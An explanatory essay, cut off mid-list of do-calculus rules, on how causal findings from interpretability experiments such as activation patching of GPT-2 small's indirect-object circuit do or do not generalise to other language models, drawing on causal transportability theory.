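# When a causal finding about one language model holds for other language models

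## How causal findings are made inside one language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its output by studying its internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and compares inputs with outputs. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher deliberately changes some of the activity inside a language model while it processes a sentence (an intervention) and records how the output changes. A result of the form "changing this part changes that output" is a causal finding. Each finding comes from a particular trained network (a model instance), with its own architecture, starting weights and training data. People usually want to draw conclusions about other models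 too, often much larger ones, and it isn't obvious when those conclusions are justified.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

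The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Each component reads the stream, computes an update and adds it back in. The stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus the updates from all earlier components, so it makes sense to ask how much a single component contributed.

A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a "query" at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" at every position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on the token at that position. The head then adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's weight is high. The MLP block works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there.

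A model's activations are the numbers that these components produce for a given input. The model computes new activations for each input, but its weights stay fixed after training. The interventions below change the activations, not the weights.

### A task to experiment on

The example used throughout comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards, with 124 million parameters, 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), one of several recent papers that still use it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is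 called indirect object identification, or IOI.

IOI is more convenient than important. As *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and the experimenter can vary names, places, objects and sentence pattern separately. The usual score is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this score because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. Also, because components add their outputs to the residual stream, their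 effects on the logit difference roughly add up.

### Ablation

The crudest intervention is to switch off a component and measure how much worse the model does. Setting the component's output to zero is one way to do this, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average level of what they normally receive. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences kept the original templates but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The averaged output still reflected the sentence's grammar and the presence of names, but no longer carried information about which name was repeated.

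Ablation measures how much the output depends on a component while the rest of the network keeps running. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that ordinarily do most to produce "Mary", the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They guess that this compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this. A small effect under ablation can therefore mean that a component does nothing or that it has a substitute.

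### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective. It swaps in activations from a second, closely matched sentence, so the two versions differ only in what the experimenter chose to vary. For IOI it might go like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the experimenter saves its activations. The logit difference (Mary minus John) is positive.
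2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary". Now "John" is the right answer, and the same difference is negative.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen component the experimenter overwrites the output with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, expresses the outcome as a restored fraction, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). If the clean difference were 3.5 and the corrupted difference −3.5, a patch that brought the difference to 0 would restore half of the behaviour.

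Patching can also put corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising"). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this is not symmetric with putting clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising"). Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the output needs both components A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone does damage. If either component is enough, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A alone has no effect, so noising each in turn would miss both.

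The choice of corrupted sentence determines what the experiment can find. In the example above, the corruption changes both the name of the indirect object and its position in the sentence. If the corrupted sentence were instead "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer would change from Mary to John but still be the second name, so patching would find components that carry the name and miss those that carry only its position. A patching result always concerns a contrast between two sets of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that it does not describe behaviour outside them.

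### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) using path patching, a refinement of ordinary patching. Ordinary patching lets a changed head affect everything after it. Path patching isolates a single connection by changing only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver and holding the other heads at their original values.

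The search started at the output and worked backwards, first to heads that directly affect the logits, then to heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on towards the input. The result was 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Below, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", copy information about the token before it, the first "John" |
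| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the "and" that followed the first; this also marks the name as repeated and where it stood |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from John (S is for subject) |
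| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same with the sign reversed, lowering the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

The circuit finds the repeated name, rules it out and copies the remaining one. The evidence for these steps varies in quality, but it is strong for the name movers. When given the vector for a name, these heads put that name among their five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Three of the early heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) are called "fuzzy" because their attention also spreads over other tokens. Wang and colleagues speculate that the model has negative name movers to hedge against confident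 mistakes.

The S-inhibition heads could be transmitting "avoid John" or "avoid the name in first position". Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in activations from sentences where one was reversed or randomised and the other was intact. The heads carried both signals, but position had the larger effect. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals reversed, the model predicted John about as strongly as it had originally predicted Mary.

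### Faithfulness

A circuit is a claim that these parts suffice, and faithfulness is the test of that claim: ablate everything outside the circuit and compare what remains with the whole model. For IOI the full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance. (Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. They left the MLP blocks in place, and the model failed at the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer.)

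Faithfulness alone is a weak test. A circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's score than the complete circuit did, although it leaves out heads that have been shown to matter once others fail. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same heads are removed from both. Removing random sets of heads produced small gaps between the two, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing some of what the model uses.

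The score also depends on how one ablates, so "87% faithful" means little unless one knows which test produced it. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, replace activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted sentence, and accept a circuit at 80% of the model's performance. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a token-copying task to compare two tests, one that keeps only a circuit's selected connections and a looser one that keeps every outgoing connection of its components. The looser test inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

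### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations. If h is the residual stream at some layer, the experimenter replaces it with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the size and sign of the change. Steering relies on the observation that many features (properties of the input that the model represents) correspond to directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing a request. Steering tests whether adding a multiple of v is enough to change behaviour, but it doesn't show that v is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

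The closest equivalent for IOI is an experiment by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They searched for a single direction that encodes the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, just past the S-inhibition heads. They then exchanged only the part of the activation along that direction between pairs of sentences with the first two names in opposite order. The size of the change therefore depends on the pair, whereas a steering vector is usually the same for every input. The model switched to the wrong name in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% when they exchanged the entire residual stream at that point.

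They also showed how this kind of experiment can mislead. The same search inside the layer 8 MLP block found a direction along which patching cut the logit difference by 46.7%, even though exchanging the block's whole activation did not reduce it at all. The direction combined a part that varied with the order of the names but had no path to the output and a part that could change the output but hardly varied on normal sentences. Patching along this direction carried the first part's variation into the second, which opened a route to the output that the model does not ordinarily use. Adding a vector can also open such a route, so successful steering is evidence that the vector can control the output, but only weak evidence about how the model ordinarily produces it.

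Finding good directions is itself a problem. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) edited a model's activations on the indirect object identification (IOI) task by subtracting some feature vectors and adding others. Vectors computed from labelled names and positions gave better control than vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into features without labels.

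### Why the same few models keep appearing

All of these methods involve stopping a computation partway and overwriting part of it, which requires access to the model's weights. Researchers outside the big companies therefore work on models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Tigges and colleagues chose Pythia because it comes in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 saved checkpoints for each.

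Researchers tend to study smaller models because they need less compute. Patching components one at a time takes more runs the more components there are, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a sparse autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. Researchers also tend to stay with models that existing tools support. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication study, ran GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B through TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, for which others had already trained sparse autoencoders.

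These are sound practical reasons, but they do not make the models a representative sample. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) observes that the available models mostly reflect particular research or commercial interests. The models people most want to know about are often closed. Outsiders can only send and receive text, so they cannot perform any of the interventions described above. Company researchers can experiment on their own models, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that corporations publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest.

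Wang and colleagues hoped that their circuit would serve as model organisms do in biology, where work on one species leads to discoveries about others. Suppose that some closed model also completes the sentence with "Mary" nearly every time. In GPT-2 small, the source model, overwriting the output of four heads in layers 7 and 8 can change the answer to "John". The closed model, the target, has a different number of layers and different training data, so a head numbered 7.3 in it need not play the same role as head 7.3 in GPT-2 small. Nobody has done the experiment on the closed model. What would justify the claim that it also contains heads that detect the repeated name and turn attention away from it, and that interfering with them would have the same effect?

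## What a single-model finding claims, and about which population

Whether a finding in GPT-2 small holds for other language models depends partly on what the finding describes. For most results in this field, a researcher makes the same intervention on many inputs and reports the average change in the output. In a study of one network, that average is taken over many inputs but only one model.

### Four levels of sampling

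An experiment on language models can vary at least four things:

- Prompts. The researcher runs one trained network on many sentences, and the average describes how that network responds to sentences of that kind.
- Random seeds. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Training the same design again with new seeds gives several networks to average over.
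- Training recipes. Here the researcher varies choices that developers make on purpose, such as the data, the size of the model or the learning rate.
- Models. Finished models from different developers differ in recipe and seed at once, and often in how their developers fine-tuned them afterwards.

The indirect object identification (IOI) study by Wang and colleagues varied only the prompts. Its 100,000 sentences give very precise estimates for GPT-2 small on 15 templates, but the study sampled only one model.

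A little notation shows why more prompts don't help. Suppose the effect of an intervention in model m on prompt p is

effect(m, p) = μ + a_m + b_p + e_mp

where μ is the average over all the models and prompts of interest, a_m is how far model m departs from that average, b_p is the same for prompt p, and e_mp is whatever remains. If a researcher draws M models and n prompts at random and tests every model on every prompt, the variance of the resulting mean is

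τ²/M + β²/n + σ²/(Mn)

where τ², β² and σ² are the variances of a, b and e. Extra prompts shrink the second and third terms. With one model, M is 1 and the first term stays at τ² however many prompts the researcher adds. A single model also gives no estimate of τ, because it takes at least two values to estimate a spread. The researcher ends up with a precise figure for μ + a_m and no way to tell how much of it is μ.

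Here is an invented example. Suppose researchers find the counterparts of the S-inhibition heads in five models and ablate them. Accuracy falls by 40, 55, 10, 48 and 32 percentage points. They used 10,000 prompts per model, so each figure is accurate to about one point. The mean is 37 and the standard deviation between models is 17.4. The 95% prediction interval for a sixth model is then

37 ± 2.78 × 17.4 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 37 ± 53

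or roughly −16 to 90. (The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution for a sample of five. Under the root, the 1 allows for the sixth model's own departure from the mean and the 1/5 for uncertainty about the mean itself.) So ablation might wreck the behaviour in the sixth model, do nothing, or even help a little. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is narrower, about 15 to 59, but it concerns the average over models and not the next model. A million prompts per model would leave both intervals almost unchanged.

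A researcher who had tested only the first model would have reported 40, give or take a point, and one who had tested only the third would have reported 10 with the same confidence. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that effects follow a normal distribution and that all six models are random draws from one population.

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) similarly distinguishes fixed factors, which the experimenter holds at a chosen value, from random factors, whose values the experimenter samples. A claim to generality covers only the random factors. In the paper's example, three language models look for checkmate in one move. The experimenter fixes the number of worked examples in the prompt and samples the chess positions at random from a pool, so the study can support a conclusion about new positions but not about a different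 number of worked examples.

They define external validity as the probability that two independent repetitions of a study, each of the same size, give results within a chosen tolerance of each other. The IOI study would probably score high, because GPT-2 small should give nearly the same average on another 100,000 sentences from the same templates. But GPT-2 small is a fixed factor in that repetition, so a high score would give no evidence about Pythia or Llama.

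### Describing one case and generalising

If OpenAI retrained GPT-2 small from new starting weights, the result would be a different model instance, even if it had the same name. Whether that matters depends on the aim of the research. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* borrows two terms from psychology to distinguish two aims. Idiographic research describes an individual case, and nomothetic research looks for general rules. A company that wants to know whether its own model has a particular weakness needs only idiographic research, and a list of head numbers is enough. Wang and colleagues hoped that their circuit would serve as a model organism, which is a nomothetic aim and requires a population to generalise to.

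That population is hard to define. "Language models" could mean every existing model, every model that someone could train with current methods, or the models that companies will release next year. In a random sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. A model that doesn't exist yet has no chance, and neither does a closed model if the experiment requires its weights.

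Researchers rely heavily on a few convenient models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what transformers know about syntax. Google's BERT, from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The reviewers attribute this to BERT's early availability, strong baseline performance and suitability for many research questions. *Modelpedia* (2026), an automated catalogue of 1,026 findings about models from papers at the ICLR conference, shows that among language models, researchers strongly prefer the newer Llama, GPT and Mistral families.

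König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that some companies evaluate many variants privately and publish only the best score, which makes those companies' training choices look better in the public record than they are.

The available models are also not independent of one another. EleutherAI trained all sizes of Pythia on the same collection of English text, so an effect that appears in five sizes of Pythia could depend on something in that collection. Finding the effect in five sizes is stronger evidence about language models in general than finding it in one, but weaker than finding it in five unrelated models.

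Without a random sample of models, extending the finding to a new model requires an argument about which properties matter and whether the new model shares them. Statistics on the prompts can't supply that argument. *Toward a Theory* proposes several ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond, such as in their function and their position in the network.

### What kind of causal claim the evidence supports

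A claim can go beyond its evidence even when it concerns only the model in the experiment. In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the intervention class (the manipulations needed to estimate it) and the equivalence class (all the hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart).

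A researcher studying refusal might train a classifier to predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. The estimand is then how well the activations predict refusal. If the researcher instead adds a vector to the activations and counts refusals, the estimand is the change in the refusal rate. One of these quantities can be large while the other is small. Even if adding the vector changes the refusal rate, a further experiment is needed to show whether the model ordinarily uses that direction to refuse.

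Joshi and colleagues sort questions by their rung on the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. In the table, h is the activation, y is whether the model refuses, and do(h := h̃) means the experimenter sets h to the value h̃.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports |
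|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Does h help to predict y? Formally, p(y \| h) ≠ p(y) | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
| 2. Intervention | Does setting h change y? Compare p(y \| do(h := h̃)) with p(y) | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, what change to h would have made it refuse? | This intervention would have caused refusal on this one run |

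A rung 2 result does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). To extend a rung 3 result to other prompts, the researcher also needs a structural model of how the parts interact.

In Joshi and colleagues' account, an activation patching experiment identifies an average over prompts, computed inside one pretrained network. Reaching a higher rung of the causal ladder changes the kind of claim one can make about that network, but it doesn't add any networks to the sample. A finding could reach rung 3 in GPT-2 small without showing whether it holds in Llama. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask authors, in their checklist, to state what a claim applies to "and not beyond". Their sample answer is GPT-2 small on English subject-verb agreement, and it excludes larger models, other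 languages and other tasks.

To measure how often a claim's wording doesn't match its evidence, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its language. For example, patching counted as rung 2, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" counted as rung 3. Excluding one claim that had no method to score, 99 of 185 claims (53.5%) used language from a higher rung than their method. The language was one rung too high in 76 claims (41.1%) and two rungs too high in 23 (12.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 44% to 63%.

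These figures are less reliable than they look. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the method's rung, 0.56 for the claim's rung and 0.11 for the annotators' confidence. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, so agreement on the claim's rung was too low. All seven models agreed on the claim's rung in only 34% of cases, and the share of claims marked as too strong ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model.

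The rate depends on how one reads a few common words. "The circuit", for example, may only mean "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested on conventional wording like this, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also classify "encodes" inconsistently, placing it on rung 3 in the annotation guide but treating it as a claim of association in the checklist for authors. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy. The annotation supports the modest conclusion that readers can easily take many published sentences to mean more than the experiments established.

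In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited 10 interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on the assumptions that would justify its causal claims. Two human coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such sections, though some of the other counts depended on the coding rules.

Neither audit measures how often authors extend a result from one model to all models. The scheme used by Joshi and colleagues would give the same gap score to "these heads copy the name in GPT-2 small" and "these heads copy the name in language models."

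### From one training recipe to another

König and colleagues' framework makes the model, or at least the way it came about, an explicit part of the effect. Their subject is changes to training, such as adding mathematical text to the data. They write ψ for the training recipe, which covers everything the developer controls, including the architecture, the data and the seed. With a for the change and y for the outcome, the recipe-specific treatment effect is

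τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. (This τ is an effect, unlike the τ² above, which was a variance.) One can use the same form for interventions on activations by letting a be an ablation or a patch and ψ the recipe that produced the network. Written this way, "the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads" is incomplete until someone says in which model.

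The framework takes four kinds of validity from the social sciences, and all four apply to the IOI circuit. Statistical validity is whether the sample is large enough for a reliable estimate, and 100,000 sentences are plenty for an average over those templates. Internal validity is whether the estimate reflects a causal effect. Patching does well here because the experimenter makes the change and keeps everything else the same. Construct validity is whether the treatment and outcome represent what the researcher wants to study. For example, a logit difference between two names might be a poor measure of keeping track of people in a story. A single-model study is weakest on external validity, which is whether the effect also holds for the recipe that matters.

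A common economy is to experiment on smaller models made with a scaled-down version of the same recipe. König and colleagues call these proxy models. They are cheap enough to train many times and to experiment on properly, so statistical and internal validity needn't suffer. Carrying the result over to the large model unchanged then requires

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

where ψ is the target recipe and ψ′ the proxy. Experiments on proxies measure only the right-hand side. A researcher can repeat them at several small sizes and find a steady effect, or one that changes smoothly with size, but extending the pattern assumes that nothing breaks it between the largest proxy and the target. No quantity of small-model data can test that assumption. König and colleagues conclude that someone has to run additional experiments at a larger scale.

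Proxies have nevertheless worked well for some purposes. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. Proxies have the best record at predicting pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. They have been less reliable for other purposes. Several groups report that scaling laws (formulas for how results change with size) hold only while the mix of training data stays the same, and conclusions about which data to use can reverse when developers change other training settings. Smaller models also can't show a behaviour that appears only above a certain size. The success of scaling laws for loss therefore gives little reassurance about circuits, for which nobody has a comparable record of predictions.

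Testing many different recipes has a drawback of its own. It yields the average effect over some distribution of recipes Π,

τ̄(a, y; Π) = E_{ψ∼Π}[τ(a, y; ψ)]

which need not equal the effect for any recipe in particular. In the invented example the average was 37 points, and none of the five models had an effect of 37. Adding models sharpens the average, but if effects really differ between recipes, a sharp average can still be a bad guess for the next one. To do better, a researcher needs to know what makes the effect large in one model and small in another, and has to state which of those things differ in the target. Selection diagrams, causal graphs that mark where two settings may differ, are a way of writing this down.

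### What changes when only the seed changes

König and colleagues count the seed as part of the recipe, but it should be considered separately because nobody chooses a seed for its content. Two models that differ only in seed are about as similar as separately trained models can be. If they behave differently, models that also differ in data and architecture will probably differ at least as much.

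van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. The code, the text collection and the training settings stayed the same. The seeds changed the starting weights and the way documents were packed into batches. Final accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent within each size. The individual answers were much less so. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of one reference run using Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the finished models scored about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that would mean two runs pick the same option on roughly 62% of the questions. Models with the same accuracy can evidently get different questions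 right.

They also found two outliers, both among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average. A researcher who had only one of those two models would have been studying an unusual model.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the runs at each size and compared the models' full next-token probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(s) log[p(s)/p′(s)]. Here p and p′ are two models' probabilities for token s, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. The paper averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text held out from training.

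Among the fully trained models, the larger ones agreed with each other more than the smaller ones did. The smallest differed from each other about as much as untrained networks do, which is only a little, because untrained networks all give every token almost the same probability. Models trained from different seeds gave more similar probabilities for common tokens and for function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than for rare tokens, nouns, verbs and adjectives. "Mary" is a noun, so the IOI task involves a kind of word on which the models agreed less. But the models also agreed strongly on tokens that the context made very predictable, so they may agree more on a name in a sentence written to make it predictable than on nouns in general.

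Whether seeds seem to matter depends on how much the score averages over. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss between seeds was only about 0.008 for 300-million-parameter models, and it was nearly as large when only the starting weights or only the data order changed. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models, even with the data order fixed. Loss averages over many tokens, so differences on particular tokens can cancel out, while a benchmark depends on far fewer items. Safety behaviour varies too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that which jailbreaks work on a model depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data.

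These are all measurements of outputs, and they don't show directly how much a patching effect varies between seeds, because two runs can give different answers using the same mechanism or the same answers using different mechanisms. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) comes closer because it reports the effect of a deliberate change, although the change was to training rather than to activations. A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on artificial sequences before any ordinary text. Across three seeds, the gain in average test score was steady, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported that the change harms grammar or that it helps, depending on the seed.

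Three seeds are enough to expose a reversal like that, but they give a poor estimate of how much results vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, estimated the standard deviation between seeds at 4.4 percentage points from three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The 4.4-point estimate was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. A researcher who repeats a patching experiment on three seeds can report whether the effect appeared in all three, but will know very little about how much the result from a fourth might differ.

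## The theory of transporting causal effects

If an intervention has different effects in different models, its average effect across many models may poorly predict its effect in the next one. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed another approach for medicine and the social sciences, where a researcher might run a trial in one city and want to know what the treatment would do in another. The researcher first states which mechanisms may differ between the two cities, then uses the theory to determine whether the trial result carries over and what correction it needs.

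Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. They complain that earlier writing on generalising mostly lists "threats", or things that can go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions that would justify it. One reason they give is that citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites objections.

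### Structural causal models and do(x)

The theory describes each population by a structural causal model, which has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model
- variables V₁ to Vₙ, which the model explains
- a function for each of these, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, u), where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ
- a probability distribution P(u) over the background variables

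Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example has z = f_Z(u_Z), x = f_X(z, u_X) and y = f_Y(x, u_Y). The causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, which here gives Z → X → Y. The lack of an arrow from Z to Y is also an assumption. It means that changing Z makes no difference to Y as long as X and Y's background factors, u_Y, stay the same. If two variables share an unmeasured cause, a dashed two-headed arrow joins them. Researchers rarely know the functions, so the theory is about what follows from the diagram and the data alone.

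The notation do(x) stands for an intervention that replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model. It can differ from P(y | x), the distribution among cases where X happened to equal x, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. Activation patching carries out this operation almost literally, with a component's output as X.

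### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the theory with three examples. In each, a randomised trial in Los Angeles has measured the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y, and someone wants to know the effect in New York. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York.

In the first example, the trial reports its results by age group, Z, and New York has an older population. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the New York effect is the Los Angeles effect for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution:

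P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from something like a census. Demographers have made adjustments of this kind for over a century, but the assumption that the age-specific effects are the same needs a defence.

In the second example, Z is language skill. Nobody recorded age in either city. Skill tends to go with age, but it has no influence of its own on who takes the treatment or how they respond. The data show that skill levels differ between the cities. If the reason is that New Yorkers acquire their skills younger, and the two cities have the same age distribution, then the Los Angeles result holds without any adjustment:

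P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

Adjusting for language skill anyway would give the wrong answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the people in each city are old, and the treatment works for 80% of the young and 40% of the old, and so for 60% overall. In Los Angeles, 20% of the young and 80% of the old have high language skill. Most highly skilled people there are old, so the treatment works for only 48% of them, compared with 72% of the less skilled. In New York, 60% of the young and 80% of the old have high skill, which makes 70% of the city. Weighting the Los Angeles results by New York's skill levels gives 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 72, or about 55%, when the right answer is still 60%.

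Suppose instead that skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, and that 70% of New Yorkers have high skill because five in six of them are old. The treatment would then work for about 47% of New Yorkers. Both formulas are wrong, since one still gives 60% and the other 55%. A survey of language skill would find the same 70% in either version of New York, so the researcher couldn't use it to tell which version is true. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result transports is a causal matter and not a statistical one. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which a hidden common cause can change between domains and the target domain has data only on a proxy for it. The paper proves that data from several source domains can still identify the target effect under certain conditions.

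The third example makes Z a biological marker, such as cholesterol level, that lies on the causal path from the treatment to the disease. The treatment also affects the disease by other routes, and hidden factors influence both who takes it and who falls ill. The two populations differ in how strongly the marker responds to the treatment. The age formula is wrong here because the treatment itself changes Z, so the weights have to describe the marker in people who receive the treatment. If no hidden factor affects both the marker and the choice of treatment, researchers can get those weights by watching New Yorkers who already take it:

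P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

If such a factor exists, P*(z | x) gives the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim note that researchers could then measure the treatment's effect on the marker by running a second experiment in the target, which would cost more.

### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram records where two populations may differ. It takes the causal diagram that both share and adds an arrow Sᵢ → Vᵢ from an extra "selection node" wherever the function fᵢ or the distribution of the background factors Uᵢ might differ between them. In the examples above, the selection node points to age, to language skill and to the marker respectively. Leaving out a selection node means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both populations. Moving from Los Angeles to New York then means conditioning on S = s*, so P*(y | do(x)) can be written as P(y | do(x), s*).

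An effect is transportable if observations and experiments in the source, together with observations in the target, determine a unique value for it in every model that fits the selection diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim test for this by rewriting P(y | do(x), s*) until S appears only in terms that contain no do. Terms with S but no do come from observations in the target, and terms with do but no S come from the source experiment. A term with both would require an experiment in the target, which the researcher can't run.

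The rewriting uses the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995. They depend on which paths through the diagram are blocked. Conditioning on a variable blocks a path that runs through it, except where two arrows meet head to head. There the path is blocked to begin with, and conditioning on the meeting point (or on anything it affects) opens it. Roughly, the rules say:

1. Drop an observation of Z if every path from Z to Y is blocked.
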